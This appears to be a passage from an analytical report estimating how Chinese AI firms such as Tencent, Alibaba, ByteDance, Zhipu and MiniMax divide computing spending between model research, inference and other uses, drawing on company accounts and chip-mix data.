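Tencent protected advertising, among other uses, during the shortage. On the May call, Mitchell explained that GPUs in the advertising system pay off quickly because better targeting brings more clicks and therefore more revenue, while GPUs that train Hunyuan are a longer-term investment. Lau placed GPU rental between the two, saying Tencent can charge customers for depreciation plus a margin.

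The systems that choose advertisements and videos have also started to resemble language models. By May, Tencent had moved its advertising recommendations to a single system built on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and had enlarged its short-video recommendation model. It enlarged the advertising model again in the second quarter. These models are much smaller than a frontier language model, but they run every time a user opens a feed. Developers also have to retrain them as tastes and products change, so advertising uses some computing for training, but not for training frontier models.

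Tencent says users spent over 20% more time on its short videos than a year earlier. In the first quarter, advertisers used its automated campaign tool for about 30% of their spending. It is hard to know how much AI contributed to the 22% growth in advertising revenue in the second quarter. Mitchell said about two percentage points of that growth came from a new type of mobile game that earns money by showing advertisements.

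Tencent's accounts do allow a rough limit on how much more it is spending to run these systems. Using the figures in its third-quarter results announcement, we can subtract the gross profit of the advertising business from its revenue to find its direct costs:

| Advertising business, July–September | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 36.2 | 43.0 | 6.8 |
| Gross profit (billion yuan) | 20.6 | 22.6 | 2.0 |
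| Direct costs (billion yuan) | 15.7 | 20.5 | 4.8 |

Unless Tencent cut other advertising costs, the added cost of AI computing for advertising can't have been more than 4.8 billion yuan for the quarter. It must have been lower, because the 4.8 billion also covers short dramas and the ordinary costs of a growing business. The new AI products reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the same quarter. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 15.2 billion is a loss after revenue and includes staff and marketing, and the 4.8 billion leaves out the cost of developing the advertising models, which Tencent would normally record as research. Still, advertising seems unlikely to be the main reason for Tencent's sudden increase in spending, though it may use a large part of the older machines.

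### Alibaba's two factories

In May 2026, an analyst asked Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, how investors should judge the return on the company's AI spending. Wu compared AI to manufacturing and said Alibaba was investing in two factories, one for training and one for inference, with its AI data centres powering both, according to the transcript published by VectorShift. He did not give the size of either. He explained the expected return in terms of selling computing, model access and AI software to businesses. This suggests that Alibaba trains models largely to improve the services it sells.

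Wu also said that Alibaba had no idle chips. The interpreter on the call translated this as "there isn't a single card on our servers that is idle", while GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) has the milder "almost no card". A card is a circuit board carrying an AI chip. Even the stronger version doesn't mean that every chip was fully used, since an operator can assign a chip to a customer or research team that uses it for only part of the day. The claim does fit with Wu's other statements on the call that customers were waiting for access to Alibaba's models and that demand had stayed high after Alibaba raised its prices. If Wu was right, spare capacity in working servers explains little of Alibaba's spending, but this doesn't account for chips that can't yet be used because they lack a building or electricity.

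Alibaba seems to favour outside customers more than Tencent does. Wu told analysts in May that the outside customers who use more than 60% of its T-Head chips included internet companies, banks and developers of self-driving cars. Alibaba was offering them training as well as inference. It told investors in June that T-Head chips were used in both its cloud infrastructure and the inference platform through which it sells access to models. The 60% therefore includes some training by customers, and it covers only T-Head chips. If Alibaba kept most of its imported chips for its own researchers, outside customers' share of all its computing would be lower.

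In November, Wu said T-Head's best chips would go first to developing models at Alibaba and a few close partners once T-Head supplies most of Alibaba's new AI chips, according to Yicai's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Wu expects that to happen after 2027. For inference, Alibaba will buy more chips of different types, including some from other Chinese producers. Under this policy, the researchers could have first choice of the best chips while most of the total still went to inference.

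In August, Citigroup analyst Alicia Yap asked how Alibaba divided its capital spending among its services, "like the training part". According to the summary of the answer in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, Alibaba had spent 190 billion of the 380 billion yuan in its three-year plan, and better margins might shorten the payback on AI equipment from three years to between two and two and a half. The summary gives no figure for training.

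### What Alibaba's customers are buying

Alibaba's revenue targets give some indication of how outside customers use its machines. Wu reports an annualized revenue figure for "model and application services", which means paid access to models plus subscriptions to AI software. It was over 8 billion yuan in May, or about 22% of annualized revenue from all AI-related products, and over 16 billion in August, or about 32% of the June quarter's annualized AI-related revenue. The 32% share is probably slightly too high, because the 16 billion figure is more recent than the quarterly revenue and the business was growing fast.

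Most of the remaining 70% or so presumably comes from AI computing capacity, the third kind of product Alibaba names in this category. Customers can use it for training or inference. So although Alibaba talks a great deal about selling tokens, its AI customers were still spending more on raw computing in mid-2026. But the share from models and applications was rising quickly, and that revenue comes almost entirely from running finished models.

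Later results confirmed several of Wu's predictions about the cloud business. In May, Wu expected growth in revenue from outside customers to rise above 40%, and it reached 45% in the June quarter and 64% in the September quarter. Wu also expected annualized revenue from models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter, and it had reached 16 billion by August. These results support Wu's claim that customers wanted more computing than Alibaba could supply. They don't show how large the training factory is, because Alibaba could have expanded both factories at once.

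Losses at Alibaba's AI laboratories and applications fell from 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter to 10.5 billion in the September quarter, as the company had also predicted. In August, it said it expected savings from more efficient training and lower marketing costs for the Qwen app. Lower marketing costs had already reduced the loss once earlier in the year. The segment's loss can therefore shrink even if Alibaba uses as many chips for research as before, or more.

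### Superintelligence and $100 billion of cloud revenue

At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, Wu called AGI only a starting point and said the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. A company that took this goal literally might put as many chips as it could into research.

Alibaba's financial target suggests the opposite. Wu is keeping the goal of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a 20% profit margin, according to 饶. If, as assumed earlier, 40% of sales covers depreciation and machines last five years, that revenue would support about $200 billion of equipment, more than three times the 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion) plan. Some of the revenue would come from ordinary cloud services, and some customers would use what they rent to train models. Even so, if Alibaba reached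 the target, most of its machines would have to be used for customers, unless its own research had grown to a similar size.

Wu may see no conflict between the two aims, since better models attract customers, whose payments buy more chips. But only the revenue target has a number and a date, so shareholders will notice if Alibaba misses it. Alibaba can more easily change how much computing its laboratories get, because nobody outside the company knows the figure. After the new US rule of November 2026, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term plans for computing and investment, but he kept the revenue target.

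### ByteDance says little about its machines

ByteDance holds no public earnings calls, so the best information about its use of computing comes from its products and from leaks. Its model research division, Seed, describes general intelligence as its goal, but the leaked capital budgets don't include a separate amount for Seed. ByteDance has raised its spending plan for 2026. GMT Eight gives the higher price of memory chips as the only reason for the increase, and if that is right, the extra money would buy no additional machines.

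Doubao needs a lot of inference. Chinese media reported in December 2025 that it had passed 100 million daily users. That month, ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, said the Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Volcano Engine sells access to these models and also rents out computing.

User numbers are a poor guide to how much computing a service needs. Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users by early November 2026, and they used more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 智东西. That is about 10 million tokens per user, far more than anyone could read or write, because an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts. WorkBuddy had about a tenth of the daily users that Doubao had in late 2025, but it processed twice as many tokens as all Doubao models did then. That doesn't mean it needed twice as many chips,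 because the computing per token varies with the size of the model, and software can reuse some of its earlier work when an agent rereads the same text.

WorkBuddy also shows that a service can use a lot of inference while bringing in little revenue. Lau put its annualized revenue at over $500 million, which is about 1.4 cents per million tokens at 100 trillion tokens a day. Many of its users pay nothing, and Tencent says it subsidizes them to gain market share. Doubao probably earns even less from each user. On Tencent's May call, an HSBC analyst noted that Doubao was only starting to explore subscriptions, and Lau replied that consumer AI subscriptions would not become very large in China.

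### Baidu's figures by type of service

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in 2026 that the number of tokens has become the industry's favourite measure of success, but that it measures cost rather than revenue, according to GMT Eight. Baidu instead reports revenue for several kinds of AI business. In the third quarter of 2025, it earned 4.2 billion yuan from AI cloud infrastructure, 33% more than a year earlier, and 2.6 billion yuan from AI applications. Revenue from subscriptions to AI computing, part of the infrastructure business, grew 128%.

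These figures show that outside customers were renting much more of Baidu's AI computing, but not what they used it for. They also exclude two large internal uses, generating AI answers in Baidu's free search engine and training its Ernie models.

In April 2025, Li presented a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun chips, Baidu's own AI chip. Li said it could train several very large models at once, or let 1,000 customers fine-tune models for their own purposes. Fine-tuning, in which a customer adapts an existing model with its own data, is also a form of training, but Baidu would record customers' payments for it as cloud revenue.

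## The computing bills of listed Chinese model developers

None of the four hyperscalers gives a figure for the computing it uses to develop models. Two much smaller companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, come close, because they had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both rent most of their computing from cloud providers, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Renting makes the split between model development and other uses easier to see, because the company has to record the cloud provider's bill under some heading.

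### Two bills under two headings

According to its prospectus (2025), MiniMax counts cloud services for inference as part of its cost of sales, the direct cost of the products a company has sold, and cloud services for training as research and development (R&D) expense. Its definition of training also includes trying out new model designs, testing models on a large scale and building early prototypes, so the training figure is close to research compute in the broad sense.

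| Period | Research computing ($ million) | Inference computing ($ million) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47.2 | 4.1 | 92% |
| 2024 | 140.6 | 26.0 | 84% |
| January–September 2025 | 142.4 | 38.0 | 79% |

The rule can understate inference spending. A company could treat computing for non-paying users as a way of attracting customers and record it under marketing. MiniMax had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and only 1.8 million of its users paid. Its selling expenses include "user growth initiatives", a phrase broad enough to cover free computing.

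Two facts suggest that cost of sales includes most of the computing for free users. MiniMax's spending on promotion fell by 31% from a year earlier while its monthly users nearly doubled, which would have made computing for them more expensive. Its consumer apps also earned a gross margin of only 4.7%, compared with 69.4% on paid model access and other services for businesses. We would expect such a gap if revenue from the consumer apps also had to cover computing for free users, although the expense of generating video could also contribute to it. Even if MiniMax had spent its whole promotion budget of $36.2 million on computing for free users, research would still have been 66% of the total.

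MiniMax also moves rented machines between training and inference as demand changes, so the split partly depends on how it divides a shared bill.

Zhipu's accounts have a larger gap. According to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from models installed on customers' own machines. Those customers pay for the inference, so it doesn't appear in Zhipu's costs. Denain and Wu point out that Zhipu's published figure for research computing covers only fees to outside providers. It leaves out machines Zhipu owns, though these seem to be few.

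### From training operations to dollars

The accounts don't show how much of the research bill went to final training runs. Denain and Wu, who work at the research group Epoch AI, estimated this from the number of arithmetic operations that each released model took to train:

*cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

For most models, Denain and Wu assumed an Nvidia H800, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. They put utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the training software achieves, at 15–35% for pre-training, and the price at $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour.

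Suppose a hypothetical model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At 25% utilization, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run takes 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run costs $3.6 million with the cheapest combination of values in Denain and Wu's ranges and $16.9 million with the most expensive. To reflect this uncertainty, they repeated the whole calculation 50,000 times with different values.

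Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, adds more uncertainty. Much of the work is generating answers, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. At the appendix's rates, the same work would cost two to five times as much.

Companies pay for training some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Zhipu, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

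| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The dollar figure for MiniMax doesn't match the period that Denain and Wu describe. It is the company's research spending for calendar year 2024, while the prospectus figures for October 2024 to September 2025 add up to $179.9 million. The 22.6% share for final training runs still seems to be based on the larger total, which would put spending on those runs at about $41 million. Denain and Wu's middle estimate of $18 million for one video model would be 44% of that, close to the "about 40%" they report. With the smaller total, it would be 56%.

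Zhipu's $216 million also looks low. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts Zhipu's research computing at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave only $33 million for the previous six months. If the total used to calculate the 12.3% is too low, the true share spent on final training runs was even smaller.

The cost of the video model, Hailuo 02, is the least certain part of the MiniMax estimate. Denain and Wu lacked the details to calculate it precisely, and their 90% range runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the whole Hailuo family, final training runs fall to 12.2% of MiniMax's research compute, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They call this a lower bound because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. The lower figure may be the better guide to frontier model training, since a video generator isn't a general-purpose model.

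### OpenAI and the price of the largest models

OpenAI's figure also involves some guesswork. It comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter of that year. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for model development $5 billion. The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out inference that Microsoft paid for when it used OpenAI's models in its own products.

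The largest final run in that period produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Combining the low ends of these ranges gives a cost of $130 million, and combining the high ends gives $1.2 billion. MiniMax's entire research bill for 2024 would have covered GPT-4.5's final run only if the run cost close to the bottom of that range, and almost nothing would have been left for experiments. These numbers help explain why Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models.

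A company that follows others should, in theory, need fewer experiments. It can read published research, train on the answers of better models, or learn from a rival's success that a method works. Final runs should then take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Zhipu doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider estimates for three companies, with wide error ranges, too little evidence to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes only that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, despite copying.

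### Research and inference compared

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending also includes inference, and covers Anthropic as well as the two Chinese companies:

| Company and period | Research compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

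The Anthropic figures are the least certain. They come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went to computing. Zhipu's 95% is misleading because most of its customers were running its models on their own machines.

If we combine the two sets of estimates, the final training runs for released models took roughly 18% of MiniMax's computing spending and 12% of Zhipu's. So even these companies, which exist to build models, spent more than four-fifths of their computing money on other things.

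### Has inference caught up?

Both companies grew very quickly in 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan. If inference costs rise with use and research costs don't, inference should have gained on research:

| Half-year | MiniMax cost of sales ($ million) | MiniMax R&D ($ million) | Zhipu cost of sales (million yuan) | Zhipu R&D (million yuan) |
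|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 26.7 | 124.3 | 95 | 1,595 |
| July–December 2025 | 32.2 | 128.5 | – | – |
| January–June 2026 | 95.8 | 296.9 | 702 | 2,131 |

The middle row is the full-year figures minus the first-half figures. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives the revenue and gross profit for 2025, and MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), an announcement about its dealings with Alibaba, gives the R&D expense.

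Inference spending grew relative to training. Cost of sales rose from 22% of R&D expense to 32% at MiniMax, and from 6% to 33% at Zhipu. But these totals include salaries and other non-computing costs, which we have to remove to compare spending on computing.

MiniMax paid its whole staff $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, including shares, so at least $228 million of its R&D expense went to things other than pay. In 2025, nearly all of its non-pay R&D expense was computing. If inference computing made up 93% of cost of sales, as it did in the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about $89 million on it. Research would then be about 72% of the company's computing bill, or slightly more, because the $68.9 million includes pay for staff who don't work in research.

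Zhipu spent 622 million yuan on serving cloud customers, calculated as its cloud revenue minus gross profit, and presumably almost all of that went to computing. Based on Epoch AI's figures, computing was 83% of Zhipu's R&D expense in early 2025. If that share still held a year later, research computing cost about 1.76 billion yuan, or 74% of the two costs combined.

Another figure from Zhipu offers a rough check. The company says its revenue from paid model access for each yuan spent on computing, counting both training and inference, rose about 14-fold in a year. Applied to the 2025 figures, this implies a total computing bill of about 2.7 billion yuan and a research share of 77%. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because it would leave almost nothing in the R&D expense for salaries.

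In the first half of 2026, both companies still spent nearly three times as much on research computing as on inference. OpenAI's split was similar in 2024, when research took 74%, but was roughly even by 2025. In the announcement that included these accounts, Zhipu argues that inference now costs more than training for widely used models, though that wasn't yet true at Zhipu itself for the half-year as a whole.

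Serving customers may have begun to cost Zhipu more than R&D soon after the first half of the year. Half-year totals hide how fast its business was growing within the period. Its annualized revenue had reached about $1.6 billion by August. At the 25% margin its cloud business earned in the first half, serving those customers would cost about 4 billion yuan every six months, nearly twice the company's entire R&D expense for the first half. A better margin would reduce that figure, and Zhipu says it has cut its inference cost per token by 80% since the start of the year, partly by using Chinese chips. Even at a 50% margin, the cost would be about 2.7 billion yuan, which is still more than the first-half R&D expense.

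Research spending probably jumped as well, because both companies raised large sums in July. Zhipu sold new shares for about 27 billion yuan, enough to cover more than six years of R&D at its first-half rate. MiniMax raised about $2 billion from shares and convertible bonds and intends to spend 80% of it on AI infrastructure and model R&D by the end of 2027. By its own calculation, that adds $92.6 million a month, compared with R&D expense of about $49 million a month in the first half. Some of the new infrastructure will presumably serve customers. But a developer that has just raised money can increase its research much faster than its sales, so the split between research and serving customers at such companies depends on fundraising as well as demand.

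### Whose capital spending is it?

Very little of this research appears in the developers' own capital spending. Zhipu reported capital spending of 391 million yuan for the first half of 2026, about 360 million of which came with its acquisition of Beijing Hongzuan. MiniMax's property and equipment rose from $1.6 million at the end of 2025 to $74.9 million by June 2026. It may be starting to buy machines, but its main cost is still renting them.

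Cloud providers, rather than the model developers, report the capital spending. MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud $10.0 million in 2024, $75.9 million in 2025 and $75.6 million in the first half of 2026, for both training and inference. In August, the two companies agreed to raise the limit on these payments for 2026 from $115 million to $300 million, and the limit for 2028 to $500 million. Alibaba owns about 11% of MiniMax, so some of the money it invested may return to it as cloud revenue.

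Adding a model developer's computing bill to its cloud provider's capital spending can count the same machine twice. If Alibaba buys a server for 100 yuan and MiniMax rents it for 40 yuan a year to train a model, Alibaba reports 100 yuan of capital spending and 40 yuan of cloud revenue, and MiniMax reports 40 yuan of R&D expense. Adding MiniMax's expense to Alibaba's capital spending gives 140 yuan, although there is only one server. The total should stay at 100 yuan, with the server moved from cloud services to model development.

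Alibaba also bought about $0.5 million of access to MiniMax's models in the first half of 2026, and the new agreement allows purchases of up to $7.5 million for the whole year. If MiniMax processes Alibaba's requests on machines it rents from Alibaba, both companies record revenue from the same computation.

Under the assumptions we used for Alibaba's AI revenue, each yuan of yearly rent corresponds to two yuan of equipment. At the new limit of $300 million, MiniMax's rent would correspond to about 4 billion yuan of Alibaba's machines. That is around 3% of what Alibaba spent in the June and September quarters of 2026. Some of those machines would do inference, so the correction for MiniMax's training is even smaller.

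The two developers' research computing cost about 3.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 6.6 billion a year, which by the same method would support roughly 13 billion yuan of equipment. These companies have the clearest accounts, but that equipment equals little more than 1% of the 932 billion yuan Rhodium forecasts for Chinese AI capital spending in 2026. Some of it isn't in the national total, because MiniMax's suppliers include companies based in Singapore. Other developers that rent, such as Moonshot AI, would add to the correction, but they don't publish comparable accounts.

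### Do the ratios apply to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent?

It seems reasonable to apply one of the two ratios, the share of research compute that goes to final runs, to other developers. It was between about 10% and 23% at three companies whose research budgets differed by a factor of 35, and the reasons for it, such as failed runs and the need to test ideas, apply to any laboratory. An outsider who knew how much compute Alibaba's final runs used in a year could multiply that by between four and ten to get a rough figure for its research compute. The range is wide, and all three estimates date from 2024 and 2025. Some developers have since changed how they make new models. Zhipu produced GLM-5.3 by adding a month of post-training to GLM-5.2, without changing its architecture or size. When one release builds on another, it is harder to say where a final run begins.

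The ratio of research to inference is a much worse guide. Research spending depends mainly on a laboratory's ambition and funds, while inference spending depends on how much people use its products. MiniMax has 27.6 million monthly users, while Doubao had more than 100 million daily users in late 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also run advertising and recommendation systems and rent machines to others, which MiniMax and Zhipu don't do on a comparable scale.

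MiniMax spent 79% of its computing money on research and 21% on inference in the first nine months of 2025. If a hyperscaler spent ten times as much as MiniMax on research and a hundred times as much on inference, its research share would be 27%. With two hundred times the inference spending, it would be 16%. These multiples are hypothetical, but a hyperscaler's research share will be well below MiniMax's unless its research spending grows as fast as its user base.

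American companies present the same difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind could use 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's frontier laboratory 0.6 to 1.6 million. The ranges are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their machines between these laboratories and their other businesses. OpenAI's range is narrower, at 1.3 to 2.2 million, because it has disclosed its total capacity and has no advertising or cloud business on the scale of Google's to share it with.

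## What the mix of chips shows

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance don't report how they divide their machines between training and inference, but outsiders know more about which chips they buy. Some chips suit training better than inference, so the mix may indicate how the companies use them.

Arithmetic speed usually limits training and prefill (reading the prompt), while memory bandwidth usually limits decode (writing the answer token by token). One way to compare chips is to divide the operations a chip can perform each second by the bytes it can read from memory each second. Chips with a high ratio suit training and prefill, while those with a low ratio are best suited to decode.

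| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Operations per byte | Estimated number in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 310 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 590 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 74 | 1,495,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 410 | About 10,000 at each of several companies |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 1.6 | 420 | 600,000 |
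| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 470 | 650,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | 620 | 750,000 (forecast output for 2026) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | 250 | 320,000 (forecast output for 2026) |
| Alibaba T-Head, chips shipped by early 2026 | 0.15 | – | – | 470,000 |

Most of the holdings figures come from ChinaTalk, which published an estimate based on counting chips alongside the one based on workloads. The speeds follow the method of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, about 2,000 trillion. The Ascend 950 figures come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans, and the Nvidia bandwidths are the manufacturer's specifications. The H20 count is one of the more reliable because Epoch AI can calculate it from Nvidia's reported revenue from chips made only for China. All the counts are of chips sold or produced,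 so they include chips that have since failed and don't show who uses the rest.

The table omits Alibaba's newest chip, the Zhenwu M890. Alibaba is launching it this year and plans two successors for 2027, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). ChinaTalk's average of 0.15 H100s per T-Head chip covers mostly older models, so it is a poor estimate for the M890.

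Large training runs also need fast links, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and will sit idle if the data arrives slowly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's NVLink at more than ten times the speed of the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei has since built a faster network for its 384-chip CloudMatrix system, but that network still has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth.

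The United States aimed its first export controls partly at these links. After October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower links. DeepSeek and others trained leading models on the H800 anyway. A missing feature can make training slower or more expensive without preventing it, so even chips poorly suited to training may be used for some of it.

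### The H20 in two units

In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed but left memory bandwidth alone, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit those limits. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 19% more memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Together, those chips have the arithmetic speed of about 224,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.79 million.

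Which figure is right depends on the job. Take the 70-billion-weight model from the first section, with two bytes per weight. The chip performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. At the 16-bit precision that two-byte weights need, the H20 can perform 148 trillion operations a second and the H100 989 trillion. If we ignore the key-value cache, assume peak speeds and pretend that one chip could hold the whole model, we get these times:

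| Job | One H20 | One H100 | H100s replaced by one H20 | H100s replaced by all the H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 9.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Write one token for each of 100 users at once | 95 milliseconds | 42 milliseconds | 0.44 | 661,000 |
| Write one token for a single user | 35 milliseconds | 42 milliseconds | 1.19 | 1,785,000 |

ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. In this calculation, that is true only when a chip serves few users at a time. With 100 users, each reading of the weights produces 100 tokens, and arithmetic speed limits the H20 before bandwidth does. With 300 users, it is again 15% as fast as an H100. Long conversations help the H20 because the chip must also read their key-value caches for each token. Agents such as WorkBuddy have long conversations, but they also send very long prompts,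 and the H20 is weakest at prefill, the processing of prompts. The H20's value for inference therefore lies between the two extremes and depends on the product.

The choice of unit also changes estimates of the fleet's size and of the share used for inference. The A800s, H800s, H20s, 910Bs and 910Cs in the table equal about 1.1 million H100s by arithmetic capacity and 2.9 million by bandwidth, excluding smuggled chips, other Chinese brands and chips rented abroad. If every H20 ran finished models and every other chip trained new ones, inference would account for 21% of the arithmetic capacity, 50% of the chips and 62% of the bandwidth.

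The choice of unit matters much less for Huawei's newer chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. They would equal roughly 1.1 million H100s in bandwidth.

### Which jobs Chinese chips do

Most of the evidence connects Chinese chips with inference, although we might expect Chinese developers to use the 910C for training because its ratio of operations per byte is closer to the H800's than to the H20's.

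Zhipu gives the clearest example. In its results for the first half of 2026, it said it runs inference on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It also said a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was its first to serve very heavy traffic entirely from such a cluster. The main difficulty was the chips' limited memory capacity and bandwidth, which made prompts of up to a million tokens especially hard to handle. Zhipu's engineers wrote software that does extra arithmetic to save bandwidth, and assigned prefill and decode to separate groups of chips. Zhipu says these changes tripled performance on the same hardware and brought the cost per token for coding to about the level of imported GPUs.

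Zhipu said it chose these chips because of the worldwide shortage of computing, and it also wanted control over its costs. The chips' design was not ideal for inference, and Zhipu's engineers had to work around a shortage of what decode needs most.

A broader survey reaches a similar conclusion. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, read job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They say developers also use domestic chips for post-training and for training small models. Zhipu, for example, trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but that model has 16 billion weights, which probably makes it 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models.

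Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, but not how many chips it uses. Some also complicate the pattern. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its main inference system using Nvidia's CUDA software, so it was still running finished models on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance advertisement favoured applicants who could run both training and inference on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer.

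Chinese chips do better at inference than their proportions suggest. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that, after losses from networks, software and failures, Nvidia's GB300, a recent chip that Chinese companies can't legally import, delivers about three times as much inference as an Ascend 950DT. In training, it delivers eight to ten times as much as a 950DT or a 910C. The gap is smaller in inference because the work can be split among many separate copies of a model, so a failure in one leaves the others working. In a training run, one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands.

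At these ratios, replacing one GB300 takes about three 950DTs for inference but eight to ten for training. Almost any company with both kinds of chip would do best to train on its Nvidia chips first and use its Chinese chips to serve users, whether training takes 10% of its computing or 60%. So the fact that Chinese chips mostly do inference shows how companies assign their chips, but it is very weak evidence of how much computing goes to each job.

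### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Meituan, a food-delivery company, has trained a large model without Nvidia. It says that it trained LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion of its weights for each token, and Cunningham estimates the training at 10²⁵ operations:

*6 × 48 billion weights × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations*

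The 6 is a standard approximation for the operations per weight and token in training. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, so they weren't 910Cs. They were probably 910Bs or something similar, with a third of an H100's arithmetic speed. On that assumption, Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published the actual duration or how efficiently the chips ran. Cunningham places LongCat around the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, so it isn't a frontier model. But it shows that a large stock of 910Bs can't simply be counted as inference capacity.

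In November 2026 Eddie Wu said that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and that he expected them to fully support very large-scale training by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai. His forecast suggests that they can't quite do so yet. Wu also didn't specify whether "training" meant all of pre-training, part of post-training, or something in between. Still, Alibaba plans to reserve its best T-Head chips for model development, so the fact that a chip is Chinese will soon not indicate how the company uses it.

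The word "training" causes the same problem with DeepSeek. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's paid inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

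Post-training also makes it harder to infer a chip's purpose from its type. Reinforcement learning consists largely of decode, so developers can use an H20 for research as well as for serving users. Chips that are good at inference become more useful for building models as developers put more of their research computing into post-training, as Zhipu did for GLM-5.3.

Cunningham notes that companies can't easily combine chips from different makers in one large training run, because the chips' software, links and number formats differ. But they can use a mix of chips for experiments, evaluations and fine-tuning, and save their largest uniform cluster for the final run. Final runs took less than a quarter of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so a lab might do much of its work on chips it wouldn't choose for the final run.

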